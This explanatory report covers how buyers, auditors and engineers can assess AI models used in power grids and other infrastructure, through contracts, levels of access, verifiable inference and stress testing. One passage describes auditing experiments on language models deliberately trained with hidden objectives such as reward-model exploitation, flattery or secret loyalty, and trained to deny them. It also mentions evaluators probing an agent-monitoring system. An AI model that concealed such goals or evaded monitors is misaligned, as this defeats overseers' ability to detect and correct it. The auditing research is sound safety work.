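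Assessors can answer many questions by inspecting a system confidentially, so the vendor doesn't have to publish everything for competitors to see. Some AI developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company, and cryptographic checks could in principle confirm certain facts about a model without revealing it.

### What operators hold back

Operators also have secrets to keep. CISA and its partners advise them to protect network diagrams, equipment lists, safety information and descriptions of how their processes run, since these stay useful to an attacker for years. Readings such as voltage, pressure and flow normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer. The agencies also advise operators to avoid giving sensitive data to models hosted by outsiders, and warn that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government.

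These precautions are sensible because a detailed map of a power grid can show an attacker which substations matter most. But the precautions also make realistic testing harder. A vendor without the map may have to test its model on an artificial grid, as academic researchers often do. An artificial grid may leave out the ageing transformer or unusual switching procedure that causes trouble in a real storm.

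The vendor has the model and the operator has the data, so neither can run a realistic test alone. The vendor could install a copy of the model on the operator's computers, which would let the operator test it on real records without sending them anywhere. There would be some risk of the model being copied, but the vendor could reduce it with licence terms and technical locks.

### What a buyer can demand

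The contract is often an operator's best chance to obtain information, because the operator has the most bargaining power before it pays. In guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to demand several things from vendors of operational technology, but the guidance does not oblige vendors to agree.

The contract should require explicit details of a product's AI features. The operator should also request a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a piece of software, and ask where the vendor hosts its models. For the reserve model, the answer could reveal that the vendor depends on the same cloud provider as the operator's backup system. But according to the guidance, the minimum contents of a bill of materials are the same for AI as for other software, so it need not describe the training data. Thapa and colleagues consider the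 more detailed lists designed for AI to be immature. They also point out that knowing where a component came from does not show that it behaves safely.

The vendor should tell the operator if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This is one of the most valuable terms, because a vendor with 20 customers may learn of a fault from one of them months before the others encounter it. The wording would matter, because a vendor might decide that recommending too little reserve in one storm was bad luck rather than a sign of a fault. The operator could therefore ask for notice of every case in which reserve fell short by more than a stated amount.

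The guidance also recommends terms on how the vendor may use and store the operator's data, and suggests asking whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection. Finally, the contract should state when AI features can be turned on or off, and the operator should control this. That control is useful only if the operator can work without the AI. If its engineers have not set the reserve by hand for five years, turning the model off during a storm could be as risky as leaving it on.

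These vendor terms do not specifically mention test results or advance notice of model updates, and the hypothetical operator would want both. It could ask for error rates in storms and cold spells as well as the annual average, 30 days to test each update before using it, and permission to share its findings with the regulator and other customers. Without that permission, a ban on publication could hide a fault that affects everyone.

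Small utilities may struggle to obtain any of this. A grid operator that serves millions of people is a valuable customer and may be able to build its own model instead. A small town's water utility is more likely to buy a standard product on standard terms, and the vendor would lose little by refusing to change them. AI may also come built into a pump controller that the utility needs for other reasons. Even if the vendor agreed to disclose its test results, the utility might have no staff who could judge them.

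Even large buyers can't always get the information they want from vendors. Epic had about 41% of the US inpatient market in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, and a large hospital can hardly replace its whole records system over one prediction model. Rules can strengthen a buyer's position. For example, US guidance on vendor models gives banks a reason to insist on information that other customers might not get.

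Small utilities could also bargain as a group, using the same contract terms and sharing the cost of a team to assess the product. A vendor would find it harder to refuse 50 customers than one. Each utility would still have to do some of its own testing, since a model can do well at one site and badly at another, as Epic's did.

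## How much access does an outside assessor need?

If small utilities hired a shared team to assess a product, the team would have to agree with the vendor on what it could examine. One vendor might only let the team query the system, while another might also share its files and let its engineers answer questions. Deeper access makes more work for the vendor and creates more chances for a leak, so the team should know what each level of access would let it test.

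### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) contrasts black-box access with white-box access, which lets an assessor examine and run experiments on a model's weights and internal activity. It separately defines outside-the-box access as access to information about how a developer built, tested and deployed the model. The table divides these categories more finely and applies them to the hypothetical reserve model.

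| Access | What an assessor could test or find out |
|---|---|
| Queries only | How do recommendations change with the forecast, and how often were they wrong in past storms? |
| Output probabilities | Does the model's stated confidence match how often it is right? |
| Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | Does a repair for freezing fog change the recommendations for other weather? |
| Weights and internal activity | Which small changes to the inputs cause the largest drop in reserve? |
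| Training data and documents | How cold was the coldest training day, and what goal did the vendor train the model towards? |
| Staff | Which faults did engineers notice but never write down? |

Output probabilities help when an answer doesn't show how close the decision was. A model that labels some hours "high uncertainty" gives the same label whether it calculates the chance at 51% or 99%. An assessor who can see the probabilities can check whether about 70% of the hours given a 70% chance turn out to be highly uncertain.

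Documents can reveal at once what might take months of queries to estimate. Suppose the vendor trained the reserve model to minimise the average of

*a* × (shortfall in megawatts) + *b* × (surplus in megawatts),

where *a* and *b* are penalties that the vendor chose. A model that succeeds will recommend enough reserve in a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of cases. If *a* is 19 and *b* is 1, that fraction is 95%, so the vendor has aimed for a shortfall in one case out of 20. If *a* is 999, the aim is one in 1,000. Two numbers in the training code therefore tell an assessor what risk the vendor accepted, although not whether the model achieves its target in a storm.

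Access to the weights can't replace this information. According to a comparison by Casper and colleagues, white-box access alone doesn't let an assessor evaluate a developer's data or methods. An engineer could study every weight in the reserve network without learning that the coldest day in its training data was −12°C.

A vendor can give an assessor white-box access without handing over a copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which an assessor runs tests on the weights through an interface that prevents copying. This allows every white-box test in their comparison. They also suggest secure rooms and legal agreements like those that protect audits in other industries.

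### Do assessors with more access find more?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone give an assessor too little to generalise from. Nobody can try every input, so the assessor has to guess which ones matter. They also point out that queries don't let anyone test the parts of a system separately. If the vendor's service raised every recommendation below 700 megawatts to 700, the operator could not see what the model had originally recommended, and an update might remove that minimum.

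A developer that knows the test cases can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An operator that sends the same 100 cases every morning runs this risk, because the vendor sees them arrive. The operator could reduce the risk by varying the cases slightly and mixing them with real requests.

In the best-known experiment on the value of access, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the automatic scoring systems that developers use in training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim to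 get high scores. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams tried to identify a model's objective without knowing how researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

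This result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams are a small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The invented documents described the flaws openly, which gave a large advantage to anyone who could search them. Real training data would rarely describe a model's faults so clearly.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger follow-up with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers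 ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues a piece of raw text | Queries | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | Queries | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the agent writes the start of the model's reply | Queries | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering: the tool alters internal activity to encourage honest answers | White-box | 22.3% |

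The three best tools all used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

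Better prompts also had limits. Text completion found over 80% of the behaviours that the researchers had taught through descriptive documents, but the gains were modest for behaviours taught through example conversations. Those gains largely disappeared when the researchers used the stronger method of training models not to confess.

These results weaken the case for white-box access, but they don't reverse the 2025 finding. None of the agent's tools let it search the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the agent ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. Skilled people might have done better with the same evidence. The most successful techniques also required control over the exact text that reached the model, which some hosted services don't allow. A contract that promises query access should therefore state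 what kinds of query it covers.

Training data and documents therefore seem more useful to an assessor than weights, at least until interpretability tools improve. The reserve model has no hidden objective to uncover, but a vendor could easily have trained it with the wrong penalties, and the training code would reveal that mistake to anyone allowed to read it.

### When queries are enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when an auditor needs more. With black-box access, auditors can query any type of model and see how the system behaves. Google made a stronger claim in 2021 while lobbying the European Union. It wrote that there would "always be better methods" of checking performance than access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and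 call it unsubstantiated.

The claim is more plausible for narrow systems than for language models. For example, outside researchers found weaknesses in Epic's first sepsis model without seeing its weights.

A narrow model also has fewer inputs to search. Suppose an assessor wants to know which small change to today's inputs would reduce the recommended reserve most. If the model is a neural network and the assessor has its weights, a standard calculation gives the slope for every input with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Without the weights, the assessor can run the model once as normal and once more for each input, changing that input slightly. A reserve model with 20 inputs needs 21 runs, which take about two seconds at a tenth of a second each. At that speed, an image model with a million pixel values would need more than a day for the million and one runs required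 to test a single image.

Faults that appear only under rare combinations of inputs are hard to find with queries. If a fault appears only when three inputs each fall within a particular tenth of their range, it affects one combination in 1,000, and about 3,000 random queries would give a 95% chance of hitting it. A fault that depends on six such inputs would need about 3 million queries, which would take three and a half days at ten queries a second. One that depends on ten would need 30 billion queries, or 95 years. Access to the model's weights might speed up the search if the outputs change gradually as the inputs approach the fault, but not if the fault begins suddenly.

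Unlimited queries to a fixed copy of the reserve model would give the operator much of what the weights could, if the operator also knew the range of the training data and the date of every update. The weights would be more useful if the model were a small set of decision trees, because an engineer could read off every temperature at which the recommendation changes. Mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour usually need the weights as well.

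### Assessors inside AI companies

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no AI company that had voluntarily given outside auditors more than query access and limited documents. Some large developers have since gone much further. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders would instead examine the information and publish their conclusions.

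EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them.

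Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement with weaker terms, and saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of their review, although it did neither.

The internal version of a report can differ materially from the public one. Anthropic's public report in August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below a factor of two and a figure above two described as plausible. After reading the private version and other internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"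 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's accompanying study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore could not check most of the study's reasoning. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

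Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. These groups use their own methods, and for GPT-5 they examined risks such as deception and offensive hacking. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which is direct evidence that a short period of inside access can be useful.

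Some critics doubt that embedded assessors can restrain a company. In September, before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, lacked independence and could lose its access whenever Anthropic chose. METR had disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic has no veto, so it can't suppress an unwelcome conclusion. That answers part of this criticism, but it doesn't stop the company from ending the arrangement.

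In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature while researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. A financial auditor can check accounts against established rules, but an AI assessor may have to rely on personal judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't improve on that judgement or turn it into a standard.

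Attackers also target assessors. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses. To limit the damage from a leak, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames (METR, 2026). A small assessment firm working for utilities would need similar precautions if it held a grid model's weights.

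### Could a utility's vendor accept similar terms?

A vendor with 20 utility customers probably couldn't support six resident assessors. It might not need to, because a reserve model is much smaller than a frontier language model and has one narrow task. Two people spending three weeks with the vendor each autumn could run tests, read the training code and interview the engineers before winter. They could return for a shorter visit before each major update.

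The assessors would need different skills from METR's. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face argued at a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they assess. She also warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. For the reserve model, at least one assessor should know how power stations fail in severe cold. If the utilities jointly paid the team and used the same tests for competing products, the team would depend less on any one vendor and its results would be easier to compare.

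Anthropic's redaction terms would work poorly for a utility. METR mainly gives the public a judgement about risk, which can be useful even when much of the evidence is missing. A grid operator has to act on details, such as the temperature below which its staff should ignore the model. If the vendor could redact that temperature as commercially sensitive, the operator would know there was a limit but not what it was.

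The contract could specify in advance what customers will be told. The vendor could keep its training methods and weights out of every report. Customers would always receive error rates for each type of weather, the range of the training data, known faults and update dates, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The assessors would state whether anything they had left out affected their conclusions, as METR does.

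If the vendor built its product on another company's language model, the assessors could test the complete product but would have no right to examine the underlying model. A vendor could also refuse the arrangement unless a regulator had the power to compel access.

### Proving which model produced an output

An assessor's findings are useful only if the vendor keeps running the model that the assessor tested. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest host could replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. An honest vendor could also install the wrong version by mistake.

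If the operator runs the model on its own computers, it can easily check that the installed file is the one the assessor tested. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same string. The assessor computes the hash of the tested file, and the operator compares it with the hash of the installed one. If the vendor hosts the model and will not show anyone the file, the vendor can use a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof instead.

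To make a commitment, the vendor combines the weights **w** with a secret random number *r* and publishes

*c* = *H*(**w**, *r*),

where *H* is the hash function. The vendor cannot later find different weights that give the same *c*. The random number stops anyone from testing guesses about the weights by hashing them. Practical systems use more elaborate commitments, but the purpose is the same.

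When the operator sends an input *x*, the vendor returns the output *y* with a proof of this statement:

the vendor knows **w** and *r* such that *c* = *H*(**w**, *r*) and *y* = *f*(**w**, *x*),

where *f* is the model's published structure. The operator checks the proof using only *c*, *x*, *y* and that structure. A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced the output, and it reveals nothing else about them. If the assessor demanded such proofs during testing and the operator demands them in use, both can confirm that they are dealing with the model behind the same *c*.

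It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but random tests make this possible. Most of the work in a large neural network consists of multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose the vendor claims that **AB** = **C**, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion small multiplications. The checker can instead choose a list of 1,000 random numbers, **v**, after the vendor has committed to **C**, and test whether

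**A**(**Bv**) = **Cv**.

This check takes only 3 million multiplications. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime *p*, a false claim has at most a 1/*p* chance of passing, which can be smaller than one in a billion billion. The checker sees all three matrices in this simple version, but zero-knowledge proofs apply similar random tests to committed values, so the checker never sees the weights.

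Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. In 2024, the zkLLM system took around 15 minutes to prove one result from a model with 13 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a much faster prototype, FlashProve, which Anthropic researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token (a word or piece of a word).

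| Measure | FlashProve's result |
|---|---|
| One-time commitment to the weights | about 39 minutes |
| Proving speed on one H100 graphics processor | about 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Processor time compared with ordinary use | about 72 times, or 94 under the heaviest load |

At that speed, proving a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds. Proving every reply from a busy chatbot would take too much extra computation, but a customer could ask for proofs of a random sample after receiving the replies. If a host used the wrong model for 5% of replies, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of catching it. The reserve model is probably thousands of times smaller than Maverick and has five minutes between recommendations, so a similar system could plausibly prove every recommendation.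 Engineers would first have to adapt the prototype, which was designed for a particular type of language model.

FlashProve's developers used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that their protocol is sound, meaning that false claims almost never pass. They don't guarantee that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the working program match exactly. A slower verifier written in Lean gave the same result as the everyday one on every test proof, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a mismatch elsewhere.

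Some checks take less computation but give weaker guarantees or require more disclosure. Pal and colleagues propose adapting methods that keep users' data private. *TOPLOC* records a compact fingerprint of a model's internal activity and detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. The checker needs a copy of the model to reproduce the fingerprint, so the method would suit an assessor who held the weights in confidence. For a small reserve model, that assessor could instead rerun a sample of the operator's logged inputs and compare the outputs.

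### Secure hardware

An operator can also use secure hardware to identify a hosted model. The maker builds a secret signing key into a chip. As the computer starts, the chip records a hash of each piece of software before it runs, and the software can add a hash of the model file. The operator sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes to produce a report called an attestation. The operator checks the signature against the maker's public records and compares the hashes with those of the system the assessor tested. The random number prevents the vendor from reusing an old report.

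The vendor can also encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matches. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a scheme of this kind that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published in June 2025 as an early sketch. This could let a vendor install the reserve model on the operator's premises without giving the operator's staff a readable copy.

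Attestation adds far less computing work than a zero-knowledge proof because the machine runs the model in nearly the ordinary way, but the operator has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's defences against tampering. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection its H100 chips provide, according to noze. That exclusion matters most when the vendor hosts the model, because the party being checked then has physical possession of the chip. NVIDIA also excludes attacks that make the service unavailable, so a grid operator would still need a way to set reserve without the model.

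### A verified model can still be wrong

Either method can show that the test results apply to the system in use. If the assessor ran 30,000 suitable cases without a dangerous error, the operator could use that evidence as long as the commitment stayed the same. Any update to the model would require a new commitment, so the vendor could not change it unnoticed.

The proof covers only the calculation it describes. If ice has jammed a wind sensor at zero, the vendor can still prove that the committed model produced its recommendation from that reading, even though the reading is false. Software around the model may also affect the result. Solaiman made this point about AI agents, whose performance depends on the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. For the reserve model, the proof would have to cover any code that fills in missing data or sets a minimum recommendation.

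Proving facts about the training data takes more work. A vendor could commit to a set of records and prove that the lowest temperature in them was −12°C without revealing the rest of the data. But to show that it trained the model on those records and no others, it would have to prove the whole training process, which involves far more computation than producing a single output.

A proof of this kind doesn't show whether an output is safe. If the assessor's tests stopped at −12°C, the operator could confirm that the same model was running when the temperature fell to −20°C, but this wouldn't help it predict how much reserve the model would recommend.

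## Can stress tests find failures before a crisis does?

A grid operator can send its reserve model made-up data for a day at −20°C to see what it would recommend before a severe freeze happens. A stress test does this on a large scale. A simulator, a program that imitates the weather and the grid, generates the inputs and calculates whether the recommended reserve would have been enough. The tester needs only black-box access, as long as the vendor allows many queries and doesn't change the model partway through. The difficulty is finding the few dangerous cases among millions of harmless ones.

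### Sampling at random

The simplest method is to generate scenarios about as often as they occur in reality and count the failures. If the model fails *k* times in *n* runs, the estimated probability of failure is *k*/*n*. When the true probability is *p*, the typical error of this estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is

√[(1 − *p*)/(*np*)].

For a rare failure, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is close to 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of failures in *n* runs. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If the model fails once in a million runs, the tester needs about 100 million runs, which would take 116 days at a tenth of a second each. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes only 3 million runs without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem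 in aviation, where measuring the probability of a one-in-a-billion near-collision takes billions of simulated flights.

### Making failures more common

Random sampling spends nearly all its runs on ordinary days. Importance sampling generates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then corrects for having done so. Let *r*(*x*) be the real probability of a scenario *x*, and *s*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation. Each failure counts with a weight of

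*w*(*x*) = *r*(*x*)/*s*(*x*),

and the estimated probability of failure is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. If a foggy scenario is 50 times as common in the simulation as in reality, a failure in it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

In an ideal case, the altered sampling makes failures 10% of all runs and every failure has the same weight. For a failure with a real probability of one in a million, that weight is 1/100,000. After *n* runs, the relative error is √[0.9/(0.1*n*)], or 3/√*n*. It falls to 10% after 900 runs, so the test takes 90 seconds instead of 116 days.

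This method reduces the number of runs needed only if the tester knows roughly where the failures are. Suppose the model fails ten times in a million, once in severe cold and nine times on calm autumn evenings when several power stations are under repair. The tester has thought only of the cold, so cold-weather failures make up 10% of the altered runs, while autumn failures appear in only one run in 10,000. A test of 900 runs then has a 91% chance of including no autumn failures. In that case the estimate will be near one in a million, ten times too low, but its calculated error will still be about 10%. If a single autumn failure appears, its weight of 0.09 raises the estimate to about one in 10,000, ten times too high.

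Testers can reduce this risk by using early results to choose later tests. Katz and colleagues recommend doing this with the cross-entropy method, in which the tester adjusts the sampling after each batch of runs to produce more of the dangerous scenarios. But the method can concentrate on the first kind of failure it finds and miss others.

Power engineers have used importance sampling successfully. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, estimated the probability that alternating current at connected points of a grid would fall too far out of step. Some of these events had a probability below 10⁻²², yet 10,000 samples were enough to estimate it to within about 0.24%. The researchers assumed that the differences between points followed a bell curve. They also knew in advance which differences counted as failures, so they could draw every sample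 from the failures. Nobody has a comparable description of which inputs make a neural network fail. The precision also applies only to the assumed bell curve, and no grid has run for long enough to show whether that curve holds at such extremes. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) applies importance sampling to blackouts that spread from one line to the next, and there too the gain depends on choosing the altered sampling well.

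### Searching for the likeliest failure

An operator may care less about the exact probability of failure than about how a failure would happen. Adaptive stress testing trains a search algorithm to find the most likely route to one. At each step of a simulation, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a broken sensor. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give it a total score of

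Σ log *p*(*xₜ*) + *F*,

where *p*(*xₜ*) is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*. If the run ends in failure, *F* is a fixed reward. If it doesn't, *F* is minus the distance by which the system escaped, so the algorithm can tell a narrow escape from a comfortable one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the likeliest gets the highest score.

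For the reserve model, the distance could be the number of megawatts left over. Suppose the algorithm finds two ways to exhaust the reserve. In the first, three power stations break down independently, each with a probability of one in 1,000, so the combined probability is one in a billion. In the second, a gale with a probability of one in 100 coincides with a jammed wind sensor, which has a probability of one in 1,000, so the combined probability is one in 100,000. The algorithm reports the second because it is 10,000 times as likely.

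Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. ACAS X looks up each situation in a very large table of precomputed costs rather than using a neural network. The researchers had to treat it as a black box because the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program that hid its internal state. Their algorithm controlled only the seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seeds always replayed the same flight, so the algorithm could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. A tester could search a vendor's secret model for failures this way if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

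The researchers defined a near-collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time. These figures are not failure rates, because the researchers started the aircraft on dangerous courses and the algorithm then steered them towards near-collisions.

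Some of the failures exposed weaknesses in the design. The aircraft coordinated in pairs, so when three met, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. When this happened, all three systems gave the same instruction, and the aircraft closed in on each other without separating vertically. A test with only two aircraft could not have revealed this rare fault, which the developers already knew about and were working on.

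In the remaining 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one. Katz and colleagues accept that, for this reason, stress testing gives no guarantee.

The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, and looked for encounters in which only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X allowed a near-collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. A grid operator could make the same comparison after every update, searching for a storm in which the grid runs short of reserve under the new model but not under the old one. The operator would need access to both versions, but a vendor that hosts the model might already have switched the old one off.

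*Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes closely related techniques for power grids, which search for an "instanton", the most probable of the rare sequences of events that lead to a blackout. These techniques look for weaknesses in the grid itself. Testing the reserve model would mean adding its recommendations to the simulated grid and searching for storms in which the model makes matters worse.

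### Twins, real equipment and deliberate faults

A digital twin is a simulator built to match one installation, often updated regularly with data from its sensors. It can include local details that a generic artificial grid leaves out. The New York Power Authority's laboratory hosts digital twins of large grids that span several regions, and outside developers can use them to test new technology, according to Informed Infrastructure's *New York Power Authority's Advanced Grid Innovation Laboratory Added to U.S. Registry* (2026).

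Even a good digital twin may leave out how real equipment behaves. In a hardware-in-the-loop trial, engineers connect physical devices to a simulated grid that runs in real time. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes such a trial of an AI controller that coordinates inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. After testing the controller entirely in simulation, the engineers linked it to commercial inverters in a laboratory, where they could check how it performed when messages arrived late or data links slowed down. The simulation had not captured these problems well.

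The engineers then tried the controller at two sites in Texas. At one, the voltage typically ran about 5% too high, and the controller brought it closer to the target. They compared one full day with the controller to one without it. Two days can show that the controller works in ordinary conditions, but different weather or demand might explain part of the improvement, and neither day is likely to have included a rare disturbance. Hardware trials also run no faster than real time, so a laboratory could fit only about 120 three-day cold spells into a year. It has to choose them carefully, perhaps from the worst cases that a faster simulation has found.

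The US Department of Energy supports larger facilities, including a full-scale test grid at Idaho National Laboratory that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts. Huffman (2025) reports in *TAIGR* that the laboratory has started a programme to test AI for grid operations. At its first workshop, many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their products. The programme is voluntary, so a vendor that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

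In fault injection, testers break something on purpose and watch what happens. They might replay last winter's worst storm with a wind sensor stuck at zero, or with a weather forecast that is six hours old. They don't need to know how likely each fault is, because they are only checking whether the system copes. With a list of 50 faults, replaying a three-day storm once for each pair would take 1,225 replays and about 29 hours. Testing every group of three would take about 20 days. Testers should also switch the model off in some replays, to see whether control room staff can take over.

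Attackers can cause faults too. In April 2026 the US government launched a test bed called Mjölnir, where utilities and vendors can run simulated attacks on energy models and compare how well different products resist them. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) explains that users upload the model they want to test. The hypothetical grid operator has no model file, so it would have to persuade the vendor to take part.

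### A test is only as good as its simulator

Every probability from these methods depends on assumptions about how often things go wrong. Suppose all the reserve model's failures involve a jammed sensor, and the tester assumes sensors jam in one storm out of 1,000. If they really jam in one out of 100, the estimated failure rate will be ten times too low, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

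Assumptions about which events occur together can matter even more. The search described earlier put the probability of losing three power stations at one in a billion because its calculation assumed that they break down independently. But cold can stop many stations at once, as it did in Texas in February 2021, when it also disabled gas wells and pipelines. If a severe freeze had even a one-in-ten chance of stopping all three stations, the search would have left out the most important danger as too unlikely to report.

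A simulator can also leave out a cause of failure. In the simulator that Lee and colleagues used, the sensors had no noise and pilots always followed the system's advice after a fixed delay. Real pilots sometimes don't follow it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one obeyed air traffic control instead of TCAS, which had given them the opposite instruction. A search of a simulator in which pilots always obey the system could not find that accident. The simulator also exaggerated other dangers, because it left out the early warnings that make pilots less likely to swerve suddenly towards another aircraft.

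If developers build the reserve model and its simulator from the same records, both may miss the same failures. For example, if the records include nothing colder than −12°C, the simulator may show power stations working as well at −20°C as they do at −12°C. The model could then pass every simulated freeze but fail in a real one. Using an AI weather model to generate the storms might not help, since the copies of FourCastNet trained without any strong tropical cyclones in their data could not produce one.

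Testers therefore have to check the simulator as well. During the development of ACAS X, according to Katz and colleagues, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, and engineers used the results to correct their simulation tools. Nine months of flights in ordinary operation then showed that the system needed further changes. A grid operator can't schedule a freeze, but it can set aside a few past storms when building the simulator and check whether the simulator reproduces them. If it has only three severe winter evenings on record, it can't set aside many without leaving too few to build the simulator from.

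These weaknesses affect some results more than others. A failure found in simulation is useful even if nobody knows its probability, because engineers can examine the sequence of events and judge whether it could happen. A comparison of two models may also remain valid despite errors in the simulator, since both are tested on the same inaccurate storms. An estimate that a model will fail once in a million cases is much less trustworthy, unless someone has good evidence for how likely each contributing scenario is.

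### Testing a whole financial sector

Financial regulators have more experience than most of testing many organisations at once. In a conventional stress test, the Bank of England describes a crisis, such as a deep recession, and banks calculate how much they would lose. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended similar tests for AI, writing that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also accused regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach.

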